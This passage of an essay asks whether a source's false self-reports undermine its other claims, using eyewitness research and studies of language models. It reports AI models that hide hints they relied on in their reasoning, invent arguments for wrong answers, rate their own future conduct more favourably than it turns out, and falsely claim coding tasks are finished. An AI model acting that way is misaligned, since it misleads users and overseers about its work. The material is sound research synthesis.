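Suppose a shopper says that she chose the stockings on the right for their knit. This would be evidence against her eyesight only if people with bad eyesight said it more often than people with good eyesight. Almost everyone in the experiment denied that position mattered. If nine in ten people would deny it whether their eyesight was good or bad, her denial doesn't change the odds that she sees well. The same reasoning applies to her memory, and the students who recalled the word pairs are direct evidence that people with good memories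 can give bad explanations.

None of these experiments tested arithmetic. The closest evidence in Nisbett and Wilson's review is mathematicians' accounts of their discoveries. Henri Poincaré was stepping onto an omnibus, thinking about other things, when he realised that some transformations he had been using were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. The mathematics was correct, but he had no idea what had led him to it, so he was ignorant of the process rather than wrong about it.

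A false self-report is a stronger reason to doubt a source's other reports when it is unusual, or when we know that its cause also does other damage. If a man who has drunk a bottle of wine insists that he is sober, the alcohol that impairs his judgement of himself will also slow his reactions and impair his judgement of distances, so no one should rely on him when he says the road is clear.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) draws a parallel between people's mistaken accounts of their own minds and the explanations that language models learn to give. The chemist's program may well have written its note the way the shopper explained her stockings, by giving the usual reason. But the shopper's eyesight does not depend on how she explains her choices, so a fault in one need not affect the other. The chemist cannot assume that her program's abilities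 are separate in this way, because the same model wrote both the note and the "yes".

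## What language models get wrong about themselves

Researchers can record every number a language model computes on the way to an answer, which nobody can do with a person. They can then compare the model's explanation of how it reached the answer with that recording.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two calculations that one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran side by side to add 36 and 59. One produced a rough total, somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

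Anthropic guesses that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which describe carrying the 1. It had no such examples for adding "in its head", so it developed its own method. If that is right, the model would describe carrying the 1 whether its total was right or wrong, so the false description is no reason to doubt its answer of 95.

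In the same research, the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate. Claude sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of the calculation. Their method picks up only a fraction of what a model computes, so they may have missed it. If there was no calculation, Claude's description was false and its answer was a guess.

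The program's answer to the chemist about toluene is like the sum, because the program did a real calculation and misdescribed it. Its "yes" about the compound may be like the cosine.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

People also ask models what they would do in future. A company might ask its assistant whether it would give in to a customer who insists on a wrong answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how reliable such answers are. They used six small and medium-sized models and three of the most capable ones, and ran each of the last three with and without written reasoning.

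Researchers took nine existing tests of model behaviour, covering areas such as demographic bias, giving in to pressure, cheating on tasks, lying, and breaking rules while working as an agent. Each test has many conditions. In the test of giving in to pressure, each condition is an academic subject, such as law. The model answers questions on the subject, a user disputes its correct answers, and the researchers count how often the model abandons them. They also ask the model to predict that rate for each subject.

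The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions of a test. Suppose a model predicts that it will give in 10 per cent of the time on law and 30 per cent on chemistry, and the true figures are 40 and 60. It gets a perfect score because its predictions follow the same pattern as the true rates. The researchers measure separately how far the predictions are too low. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it predicted that it would never give in.

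These are the average correlations over all the models and tests:

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The +0.24 is not enough to show even modest self-knowledge, because general knowledge could also produce it. A new driver who says she is most likely to skid on ice is right, but she would be right about any other driver too. To test whether she knows anything about her own driving, you would have to compare her answers about herself with her answers about drivers in general. Blandfort and Pawar made that kind of comparison for language models, and the general question did at least as well. Nisbett and Bellows had used outsiders' guesses for the same purpose in their study of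 the job applicant.

Other comparisons gave the same result. Each model's answers matched its own behaviour hardly better than they matched the other models' behaviour (+0.27 against +0.25). When models predicted their own behaviour from a record of how they had behaved under other conditions, they scored +0.19, while a separate model that read the same record scored +0.28.

A null result of this kind means little if all models behave alike, because a model can then answer correctly about itself by describing AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in each test was specific to one model. That share was only about 4 per cent for a test of which academic subjects a model finds hard. It was as high as 97 per cent for tests of whether agents follow a policy during a task, so there was much to know about a particular model beyond what is true of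 agents in general.

On the two policy tests, the question about the model itself did better than the general one (+0.11 and +0.22, against −0.09 and +0.02). But other models' answers about themselves did just as well (+0.24 and +0.21), so the improvement isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge. The models also saw only the opening of each task, which gave them little information to base their answers on.

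The best predictor of a model's behaviour in the study was the average measured behaviour of the other models, with a correlation of +0.53. Someone who can't test a model directly would do better to find out how similar models behaved than to ask it.

### A bias in its own favour

The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they answered more favorably. On the six tests where a high rate means harm, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap shrank to 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On the test of academic ability, where a high rate is good, they gave higher rates for themselves.

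In one test of whether models misuse tools under pressure, the bias also hid real information. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions had a correlation of only +0.06 for their own behaviour, but +0.43 when the same questions were about AI agents in general. They could apparently tell which situations were risky, but denied they would do anything wrong in any of them.

Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two kinds of question after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the correlations. But they had committed in advance to the prediction that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour, and it was correct.

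Researchers tried to give four models self-knowledge by training each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their old behaviour. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

The study can't show whether models behaved well because they recognised a test. It also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know how it behaves from one that knows but misreports it. For the more capable models, the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small improvement in self-knowledge.

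### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many recent models write out a *chain of thought*, in which they work through the question before answering. Researchers call it faithful if it describes what led to the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another was that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Some hints gave the right answer and others a wrong one.

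The researchers checked that the models were using the hints, then looked for mentions of them in the chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39 per cent. The chains that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief.

An omission is less serious than a false statement, and a model that followed a correct hint still gave the right answer. But the researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, yet in most of the set-ups they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time, and they often made up arguments for the wrong answer. In these cases the hint caused both the wrong answer and the misleading explanation. The chemist can check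 for something similar by looking at how she worded her question. If she typed "It'll keep until Monday, won't it?", the model may have answered "yes" more because of her wording than because of the compound's properties.

Anthropic warns that these quizzes were contrived and easy enough to answer without writing anything out. On harder problems, a model might have to write down its real reasoning.

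The percentages also depend on the method of measurement. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one automatic judge rated 69.7 per cent of reasoning faithful and another method 82.6 per cent. The percentages also vary with the text examined. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword count that found acknowledgements of a hint in 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models were less likely to record a decision to follow a user's preference if they had to infer the preference from something like an email.

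A model's written reasoning can also be wrong when its answer is right. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University trained a model only on correct reasoning, but the model still sometimes wrote invalid reasoning and then gave the correct solution. In another experiment, replacing correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that such results, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the newest models.

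### Knowledge that does not reach the report

One way to find out whether a model has learned that "The keys is on the table" is bad English is to ask it. Another is to check whether it gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability, as a model that has learned the rule should. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did both with 21 open models and about a thousand pairs of sentences.

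Both methods were mostly accurate, but they agreed only weakly with each other, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Song and colleagues also found no sign that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

Most of the models' answers about English grammar were right, but they were poor evidence of what the same model would do when writing. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out that the case against introspection here rests on null results. It adds that if Song and colleagues are right, models may answer questions about grammar from a separate body of knowledge that is just as real as the one they write with. That would count against the colleague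 who assumes that a fault in one part of the chemist's program must affect the rest, since even on a single subject one model can have two good abilities that are only loosely connected.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models notice changes to their own computation. Ferrara gave eight open models ordinary test questions, altered part of their internal activity while they worked, and asked whether anything had changed. In sham runs Ferrara altered nothing, so a model could not do better by always answering "yes". The probability that a model gave a stronger sign of change in an altered run than in a sham run was 0.5007, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing.

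The models' internal activity contained information about whether a run had been altered. Ferrara applied a simple statistical classifier to the internal activity of two models, and it distinguished altered runs from sham ones 95.8 per cent of the time in one and 75 per cent in the other. A model specially trained for the task classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. Another model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident when Ferrara had altered something, and its confidence scored 0.647.

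The philosopher Eno Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses in keeping or dropping its conclusions, and the information available when it assesses itself. In his example, an agent correctly works out that attackers can exploit a piece of software. A reviewer with an excellent record then wrongly warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts the warning but keeps its conclusion. Agolli argues that doing both can be the better policy if whatever makes the agent keep its conclusions responds to signs of good reasoning that aren't available to its self-assessment.

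If the chemist asks the program whether it is sure, and it replies that its reasoning about the compound was poor, she should treat that reply as another self-report. It is a reason to check the "yes", but it doesn't show that the "yes" was wrong.

These experiments don't explain the handbook note very well. A model may be unable to observe its own internal activity, but an agent's record of the files it has opened is ordinary text that the model often reads before it replies. All the false claims that Smyth and colleagues counted in their study of file reviews contradicted records the agents already had.

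### What models can report

Some larger models can detect changes to their internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected patterns of activity that represent known concepts into models while they were doing something else, then asked the models about their internal state. The models sometimes reported an injected concept and named it correctly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports a success rate of about 20 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, with almost no false alarms.

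That rate is low, but false alarms are so rare that a report is still good evidence. Ferrara mentions the objection that injecting a concept may just make a model more inclined to say "yes". Sham runs can't rule this out, because they contain no injection. But a bias toward "yes" would less easily explain why a model names the right concept.

Models are worse at naming the concept than at noticing it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could often tell that something was odd when they could not say what, and then tended to make up something common and concrete, such as an apple. A self-report can therefore be right that something happened but wrong about what it was.

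There is also evidence of self-knowledge about behaviour. Song and colleagues describe a study by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character. The models did this better than other models that had learned the same facts about them. Song and colleagues reply that differences between the models, rather than introspection, may have made each model's answers easier for that model to predict. They also describe work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then describe their code as insecure.

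Blandfort and Pawar suggest why such results can coexist with their own. The second character of an answer depends only on the computation that produces the answer, so training can connect a report to it. How often a model gives in across fifty subjects depends on many separate computations, and no single one contains that rate. Blandfort and Pawar still found some possible self-knowledge. The other models' average behaviour predicted a model's behaviour far better than its own predictions did, but predictions from models that saw the exact questions added a little, with a correlation of +0.12 for the part that the average missed.

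Models can also judge with some reliability whether their own answers are true, according to work by Kadavath and colleagues that Agolli cites. This may be the most useful kind of self-report for the chemist. Asking the program how likely its "yes" is to be right is probably better than asking how it arrived at that answer, though nobody has checked its estimates for unknown compounds.

Asking a model about its state can change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as how happy or focused they were, and compared the ratings with measurements of the models' internal activity. Artificially changing that activity usually changed the rating, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But asking the question shifted the measured state a long way, as did asking about the length of the last reply. The ratings followed the state after the question much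 more closely than the state before it, which was the one the researchers wanted to know about.

### Whether a decision and its report share a computation

A true self-report can still be a lucky guess, or something the model learned separately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore want a report to be accurate and also to come from the process it describes. They call this second condition grounding and propose a way to test for it.

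Researchers trained a model to make choices for fictional characters. For example, it chose between washing machines for Gregor Samsa, and the machines differed in five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight and trained the model only on the resulting choices, so it never saw the weights. In a separate conversation, they asked it to state the weights. Because these were random, the model could not work them out from common sense about washing machines.

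Partway through training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Model size also mattered, since some smaller models chose well but ended up with reports that tended to be the opposite of the truth.

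The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one described them accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. In the accurate models, choices and reports both depended most on layer 38 of the 64 layers, or successive stages of computation. In the inaccurate models, the reports also depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49.

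The question of a shared cause arises again with language models, but here researchers can examine the cause itself. The inaccurate models show how a system can make good decisions and still describe them wrongly, because its descriptions don't come from the computation that makes the decisions. If a report and a decision do come from the same computation, a fault in it can spoil both, so a false report is a reason to doubt the decision.

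The test has so far worked only in this narrow setting, and describing a fictional character's preferences is an odd sort of self-report. The test also requires access to the model's internals, so the chemist can't run it before six o'clock, but the company that made her program could.

### Reports that the work is done

In many of these results, including those on the sum, the grammar questions and the washing machines, the models answered well but described themselves falsely or uninformatively. This gives the chemist some reason to think that the handbook note and the program's chemistry could have separate causes, but less reason to trust the program's reports about its own work, where the bias in its own favour could do real harm.

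"The task is finished" is both a self-report and a claim about the world. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that changed code and reported that a database's missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had changed the code, but its new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

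Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work, and 37 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also found that, of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated the agent's success. The share may be lower among all false claims in such reports, because a user is more likely to notice that a program still crashes than that an agent misdescribed a file.

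*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, on tasks in a set of simulated personal apps, agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8 per cent of their failures. Suppose such an agent completes 80 tasks out of 100 and reports success on all 80. At that rate, it will also report success on about 15 of its 20 failures, so about 80 of its 95 reports of success will be correct. A report of success therefore raises the probability that a task is done from 0.80 to only 0.84.

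Agents that work more thoroughly may still misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues ran further trials in which agents had to hand parts of a file review to other agents. The reviews covered more of the files, but a large majority of those still incomplete were misleading about being incomplete.

The bias that Blandfort and Pawar found may also explain why agents overstate their success, since both errors make the model look better. But Blandfort and Pawar measured predictions about future conduct, while the studies of agents measured accounts of finished work. None of them checked whether the models with the most flattering predictions also overstate their success the most. An agent could also claim success because finished jobs usually end with such a claim, much as explanations of addition usually mention carrying the 1.

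A bias of this kind would explain why the chemist's program credited a handbook, since doing so makes an answer look better supported. It could also explain why the program gave a plain "yes" without mentioning that it had looked nothing up. It would not explain why the program answered "yes" rather than "no", because "no" would have made it look just as competent.

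## Checking a source's record for errors that go together

A source's record can show whether its errors in one domain go with errors in another. If the chemist's group has used the program for months, the log may hold hundreds of answers, many with remarks about where they came from.

### Checking the second domain directly

Suppose a translator has overstated her hours on an invoice, and a client wonders whether her translations are accurate. He can give 60 of her sentences to another translator and count the mistakes, without needing a theory about how false invoices relate to bad translation.

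If 5 per cent of her sentences were wrong, the probability that 60 random ones would all be right would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.046. So if the other translator finds no mistakes, the client can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of sentences checked gives roughly the same limit. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, he would need 300 sentences without a mistake. One mistake among the 60 would raise it to 7.7 per cent.

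The calculation assumes that the client picked the sentences at random. If he picks the ones that looked odd, he will find too many mistakes, and if the translator picks them, he will find too few. He should number all the sentences, draw random numbers, and count every sentence he draws, even those that are tedious to check. He should also draw from many documents, because 60 sentences from one manual may all depend on the same few technical terms. The checker shouldn't know about the invoice, since someone who expects a cheat may mark doubtful sentences wrong. If the sentences all come from letters to customers, the result is little evidence about her legal contracts.

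### Comparing many sources of the same kind

Often nobody can check the source's reports in the second domain. Suppose a mountain hut's weather station shows a full battery when the battery is nearly flat, and the warden has no other thermometer to check its temperature readings. A laboratory could test a few hundred stations of the same kind and record each one's error rates for battery and temperature. If the stations with more battery errors also have more temperature errors, the warden has a reason to doubt her station's temperature readings. The result would also be evidence about *s*, the probability that one quality level covers both domains.

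The test can find a link that isn't there if some stations work in harder conditions. Suppose cold causes both kinds of error, and the laboratory collects records from 1,000 stations in a mild valley and 1,000 in the mountains. In the valley, 10 per cent are wrong about the battery and 2 per cent about the temperature. In the mountains, 50 per cent are wrong about the battery and 30 per cent about the temperature. Within each place, the two errors are unrelated. But in the combined records, 25 per cent of the stations with a battery error are also wrong about the temperature, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The warden already knows that her hut is in the mountains, so she learns nothing more about the temperature reading from the battery error. Hard questions can have the same effect on people and programs as cold has on the stations. The remedy is to give every source the same questions,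 or to compare only sources whose questions were equally hard.

A few extreme cases can also create a correlation. Take twenty stations whose two error rates are unrelated, and add one that is six standard deviations worse than average on both. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average.) The correlation jumps from 0 to 0.63. It is better to calculate the correlation with and without the bad station than simply to delete it, because a station that is bad at everything may be exactly what the warden is worried about. If the correlation is high only when that station is included, an ordinary battery error is weak evidence of other errors, but a very large number of them may be strong evidence.

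The number of sources needed depends on how weak a correlation the test should be able to find. For a correlation *r*, the number is roughly

*n* = 3 + (2.80 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The 2.80 combines two usual choices, a 5 per cent risk of reporting a correlation when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes 29 sources, 0.25 takes about 123, and 0.15 takes about 350.

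These figures are for the correlation between the measured error rates, which is weaker than the correlation between the true ones. A station that misreads one temperature in five might get all of its first ten readings right by luck. Luck of this kind weakens the correlation according to a simple rule:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(*a* × *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of the variation in the two sets of scores that come from real differences between sources. Suppose true error rates average 20 per cent in both domains, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 between the domains.

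| Statements checked per source in each domain | Share of variation that is real | Measured correlation | Sources needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 360 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 46 |

So someone who checks ten statements from each of 50 sources and finds no correlation has learned very little.

### Witnesses who contradict themselves

Psychologists have run this kind of test many times on eyewitnesses. When a witness first says that the robber had a beard and later that he was clean-shaven, a lawyer will suggest that she is also wrong about the gun. The reasoning is the same as in the chemist's case, though the errors are about an event rather than the witness's own mind.

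In ordinary life it is hard to know which statements are errors. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013) describes a comparison of accounts Holocaust survivors gave in the 1940s with accounts they gave in the 1980s. The survivors repeated most of their earlier accounts, especially about central events, but changed some dates and locations. The comparison doesn't show which version of a date was right. So experimenters show people a film, ask about it twice, and compare the answers with the film.

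Gilbert and Fisher (2006), in *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, showed 168 students a three-minute police training film of a robbery. The students wrote down what they remembered, then did it again 48 hours later, some after being told to work backwards or to take the robber's point of view. Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, showed 84 German police students the theft of a wallet and collected written accounts about half an hour later and again after a week. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, had trained interviewers question 80 people twice about a film of a man stalking a woman.

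The table gives the percentage of details that were correct.

| Detail | Gilbert and Fisher | Krix and colleagues | Odinot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same both times | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Only the first time | 93 | 86 | about 70 |
| Only the second time | 87 | 86 | about 70 |
| Contradictory | 49 | 40 | too few to say |

When a witness gives two contradictory versions of a detail, at least one is wrong, so on average no more than half of such details can be right. Details that a witness mentions only once are usually right, because different questions and moods bring back different memories. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, therefore advises interviewers to identify the type of inconsistency before they judge an account.

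Scoring takes care because someone has to decide what counts as a detail. Krix and colleagues used a list of 685 possible details, under which "the thief sat at the rightmost table" counts as four. Two people independently scored the accounts of 15 randomly chosen witnesses, and their agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Odinot and colleagues had a fifth of their transcripts scored twice, with agreement of 0.83.

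### How much one contradiction matters for the rest

Contradictory details were often wrong, but witnesses who contradicted themselves a lot were not much less accurate than the others. According to Fisher and colleagues, the correlation between a witness's inconsistency and inaccuracy was generally between 0 and 0.35 across several experiments.

Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, interviewed people twice, two weeks apart, about a filmed robbery. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10 per cent of the variation in overall accuracy (a correlation of about 0.32). The researchers also divided the accounts into five aspects: the offender's appearance, the offender's actions, the bystanders' appearance, the bystanders' actions, and the objects involved. Accuracy on one aspect did not predict accuracy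 on the others.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that this is because people process the parts of a complex event almost independently. They conclude that an inconsistency reveals "little or nothing" about the rest of the testimony. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a review of how people judge other people's memories, repeats the phrase.

Contradictions in a witness's account are a weak sign of errors in the rest of it. Krix and colleagues found a correlation of −0.50 between the number of contradictions and overall accuracy at the second interview. Part of this is automatic, because contradictory details are often errors and so lower the overall score. When the researchers left those details out and calculated accuracy for the rest of the account, the correlation fell to −0.32, still too large to put down to chance. With only 84 witnesses, the true figure could be anywhere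 from about −0.1 to −0.5. The number of newly remembered details had practically no relation to accuracy (−0.03).

The correlation of −0.32 corresponds to only a small difference in accuracy. The police students' overall accuracy averaged 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If accuracy in the rest of their accounts varied by about as much, a witness with one standard deviation more contradictions than average would be about 1.5 points less accurate than the average witness. A lawyer who uses this link to dismiss a whole account is therefore dismissing statements that are mostly true.

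Some of the other results are also weaker evidence of independence than they seem. Odinot and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between consistency and accuracy. They concluded that consistency is not a reliable guide to overall accuracy, which is reasonable practical advice. But an experiment with 80 people has less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.16, and the result is compatible with anything from about −0.06 to 0.37. Contradictions were also extremely rare in these interviews, so the result mainly concerns details that people mentioned only once. In the thesis behind the robbery experiment, *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, Gilbert (2004) also reports no significant correlation between newly remembered details and accuracy.

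Finding no link between witnesses' accuracy on separate aspects of an event is especially hard to interpret. The police students gave about 120 details each at the second interview. If they had all been equally good witnesses, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 3 points. The real differences between them were therefore small, with a standard deviation of less than 4 points. If we split each account into five aspects of about 24 details each, luck adds a standard deviation of about 7 points to each aspect's score. Even if every witness was just as good at describing guns as at describing beards, the measured correlation between two aspects would be only about 0.2, and detecting it would take nearly 200 witnesses. Brewer and colleagues used a different film and different interviews, so these figures may not fit their experiment. But unless their witnesses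 differed more in ability, or gave many more details, they could easily have missed a shared ability.

### Students who recalled lists of objects

In 2016, researchers at the University of Illinois published two experiments that avoided the problem of deciding what counts as a detail. In the first, students looked at 60 drawings of simple objects for five seconds each, then took two or three tests in which they had five minutes to type the name of every object they could remember. The analysis covered 77 students. In the second experiment, 150 students studied 40 real objects on a table.

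The researchers counted the objects that each student named on only one of the first two tests. They compared this number with the student's accuracy on the objects named on both, so the inconsistent answers couldn't lower the accuracy score directly. Students with more inconsistencies were less accurate even on the objects they named on both tests.

| | All students | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
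| Drawings | −0.76 | −0.30 |
| Objects on a table | −0.46 | −0.23 |
| Both experiments | −0.55 | −0.25 |

Outliers here are students more than two standard deviations from the average on either measure. They account for much of the correlation, so a few students must have been very inconsistent and very inaccurate. The researchers similarly recommend suspicion only of witnesses who are unusually inconsistent, because nearly everyone is inconsistent to some extent.

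Without the outliers, the pooled correlation is −0.25, close to the −0.32 that Krix and colleagues found for the rest of a witness's account. If we ignore the sign, it also falls within the range of 0 to 0.35 that Fisher and colleagues describe. So the two lines of research differ more in how they describe the correlations than in the numbers they report.

The scoring may explain the high figures for all students. A computer marked an answer correct only if it matched the experimenter's name for the object. If the expected word was "sofa", a student who typed "couch" both times would be consistent but marked wrong, and a student who typed each word once would be inconsistent. So students who used unusual names or spelled badly could score worse on both measures even if they remembered the objects perfectly. The researchers also scored the tests more leniently, allowing synonyms and small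 misspellings, and say that the results were similar. But in the second experiment, lenient scoring reduced the correlation from −0.46 to −0.30. Without outliers, it fell from −0.23 to −0.15 and was no longer statistically significant.

Another possibility, which the researchers suggest, is that people differ in how sure they need to be before they answer. Imagine that Anna and Ben both firmly remember the same 20 objects. Anna names only those on each test. Ben names them too, but adds ten guesses each time. Three of his guesses are the same on both tests, and one of those three is right. Ben now has 14 inconsistent answers and is right about 21 of his 23 consistent ones, or 91 per cent. Anna has no inconsistent answers and is right about all 20. Their memories are equally good, but Ben looks worse on both measures because he is more willing to guess.

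The Illinois experiments may have encouraged guessing, because students sat in front of 60 blanks and couldn't continue until the five minutes were up. Krix et al. and Odinot et al. both told their witnesses not to guess, which would have made cautious and careless witnesses more alike and so weakened the correlation.

Willingness to guess is a shared cause of errors, but it is easier to deal with than a bad memory because a listener can ask Ben which answers he is sure of. Those answers may be as good as Anna's.

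List learning also makes it easier to detect a link. Each object is separate from the others, whereas a witness who remembers a getaway car can work out that somebody was driving it. Scorers also don't have to decide whether "trousers" in one interview and "jeans" in the next are the same detail. Noisy scoring could therefore have hidden part of a real correlation in the eyewitness studies, and strict scoring could have exaggerated the one in Illinois.

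### Later experiments

The Illinois researchers said their result needed checking with other tasks, including eyewitness tasks. Later experiments have mostly tested related questions, and some of their results are hard to reconcile with full independence.

Wasserman, Polack and colleagues (2020), in *Effects on memory of early testing and accuracy assessment*, showed people a video of a purse theft and asked about the thief and the surroundings. People who remembered the surroundings better also tended to remember the thief better, and memory for the other people present generally predicted memory for the thief best. Some participants answered questions straight away and others only two days later. Correlations need to be calculated separately for these groups, because a long delay harms memory for everything and can by itself produce a correlation when the groups are combined.

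Tsao and Tseng (2025) took a more direct approach in *Can within-individual consistency in episodic recall be used to retrospectively estimate eyewitness memory?* Their participants watched a filmed burglary and answered questions about it a day later, then did the same with another burglary the following week. People who were more accurate about one burglary were more accurate about the other, mostly because of their memory for central details. The correlation was stronger when the two films looked alike. Tsao and Tseng suggest that when nobody knows what happened at a real crime, an investigator can show the witness a staged one, check the witness's answers about it, and estimate how good their memory of the real one is.

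Errors that arise in different ways seem to be much less closely related. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* (Ost, Blank and colleagues, 2013) compared two well-known memory errors in 120 students. The first occurs when people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", and often believe that "sleep" was on it too. The students wrongly recognised 68 per cent of such missing words, compared with 85 per cent of the words they had seen. The second error comes from misleading information. The students watched security footage of a jewellery robbery, then read or heard false details about it, and some later reported those details as part of the footage. Across 30 comparisons between measures of the two errors, the average correlation was −0.01.

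Ost and colleagues then checked whether noisy measurement could have hidden a link. They estimated that, on average, about 54 per cent of the variation in the word-list scores and 57 per cent in the misinformation scores reflected stable differences between people. By the rule for luck, a true correlation would have been measured at about 55 per cent of its real size. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a measured correlation of 0.23, which corresponds to a true one of about 0.4. If we treat the average as a single correlation, the data are still compatible with a true one of about 0.3, so the result rules out a strong link but not a modest one.

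Devitt and Foster (2025), in *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, tested the same two errors in younger and older adults and added a third, in which people who have studied "snowman" and "sandcastle" wrongly recognise "sandman". In both age groups, how prone people were to one error was mostly unrelated to how prone they were to the others. This fits most earlier work, which found little or no correlation. But the earlier studies that found a link between the word-list and misinformation errors reported an average correlation of 0.13. Devitt and Foster aimed for 150 people per group, which gives a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, but detecting 0.13 reliably would take about 460. Their misinformation score also rested on four misleading details per person, too few to measure anyone precisely.

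It helps to test a source on tasks as close as possible to the one that matters. A witness's memory of one burglary is useful evidence about her memory of a similar burglary, but falsely remembering a word that wasn't on a list is poor evidence that she will accept a false detail.

### A test for the laboratory assistant

The chemist can apply this to her program the same afternoon if her group has kept its old results. The group will have put other compounds through the nine-day stability test, and if those results are unpublished, the program is unlikely to have learned them from its training text. She can question it on 60 of these compounds, chosen at random from those most like the new one.

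She should ask each question in a new conversation, using the same words as that morning and giving the program the same tools. Before starting, she should write down what counts as surviving a weekend. A colleague who hasn't seen the program's replies should then read the old test results and decide which compounds survived. If the program answers at length instead of saying yes or no, someone who doesn't know the results should classify its replies.

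A single accuracy figure would mislead her, because only about three in ten of these compounds keep. A program that always said "no" would be right 70 per cent of the time and tell her nothing. She should count the two kinds of compound separately. The results might look like this:

| | Program says "yes" | Program says "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound kept | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Compound decomposed | 9 | 33 | 42 |

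The program is right about 48 of the 60, or 80 per cent. But only 15 of its 24 "yes" answers are right, so a "yes" raises the probability that a compound keeps from 0.30 to about 0.63. With so few answers, the true probability could be from about 0.43 to 0.79. The 0.63 estimate is still better than one from the handbook note, because it comes from the kind of statement she wants to rely on.

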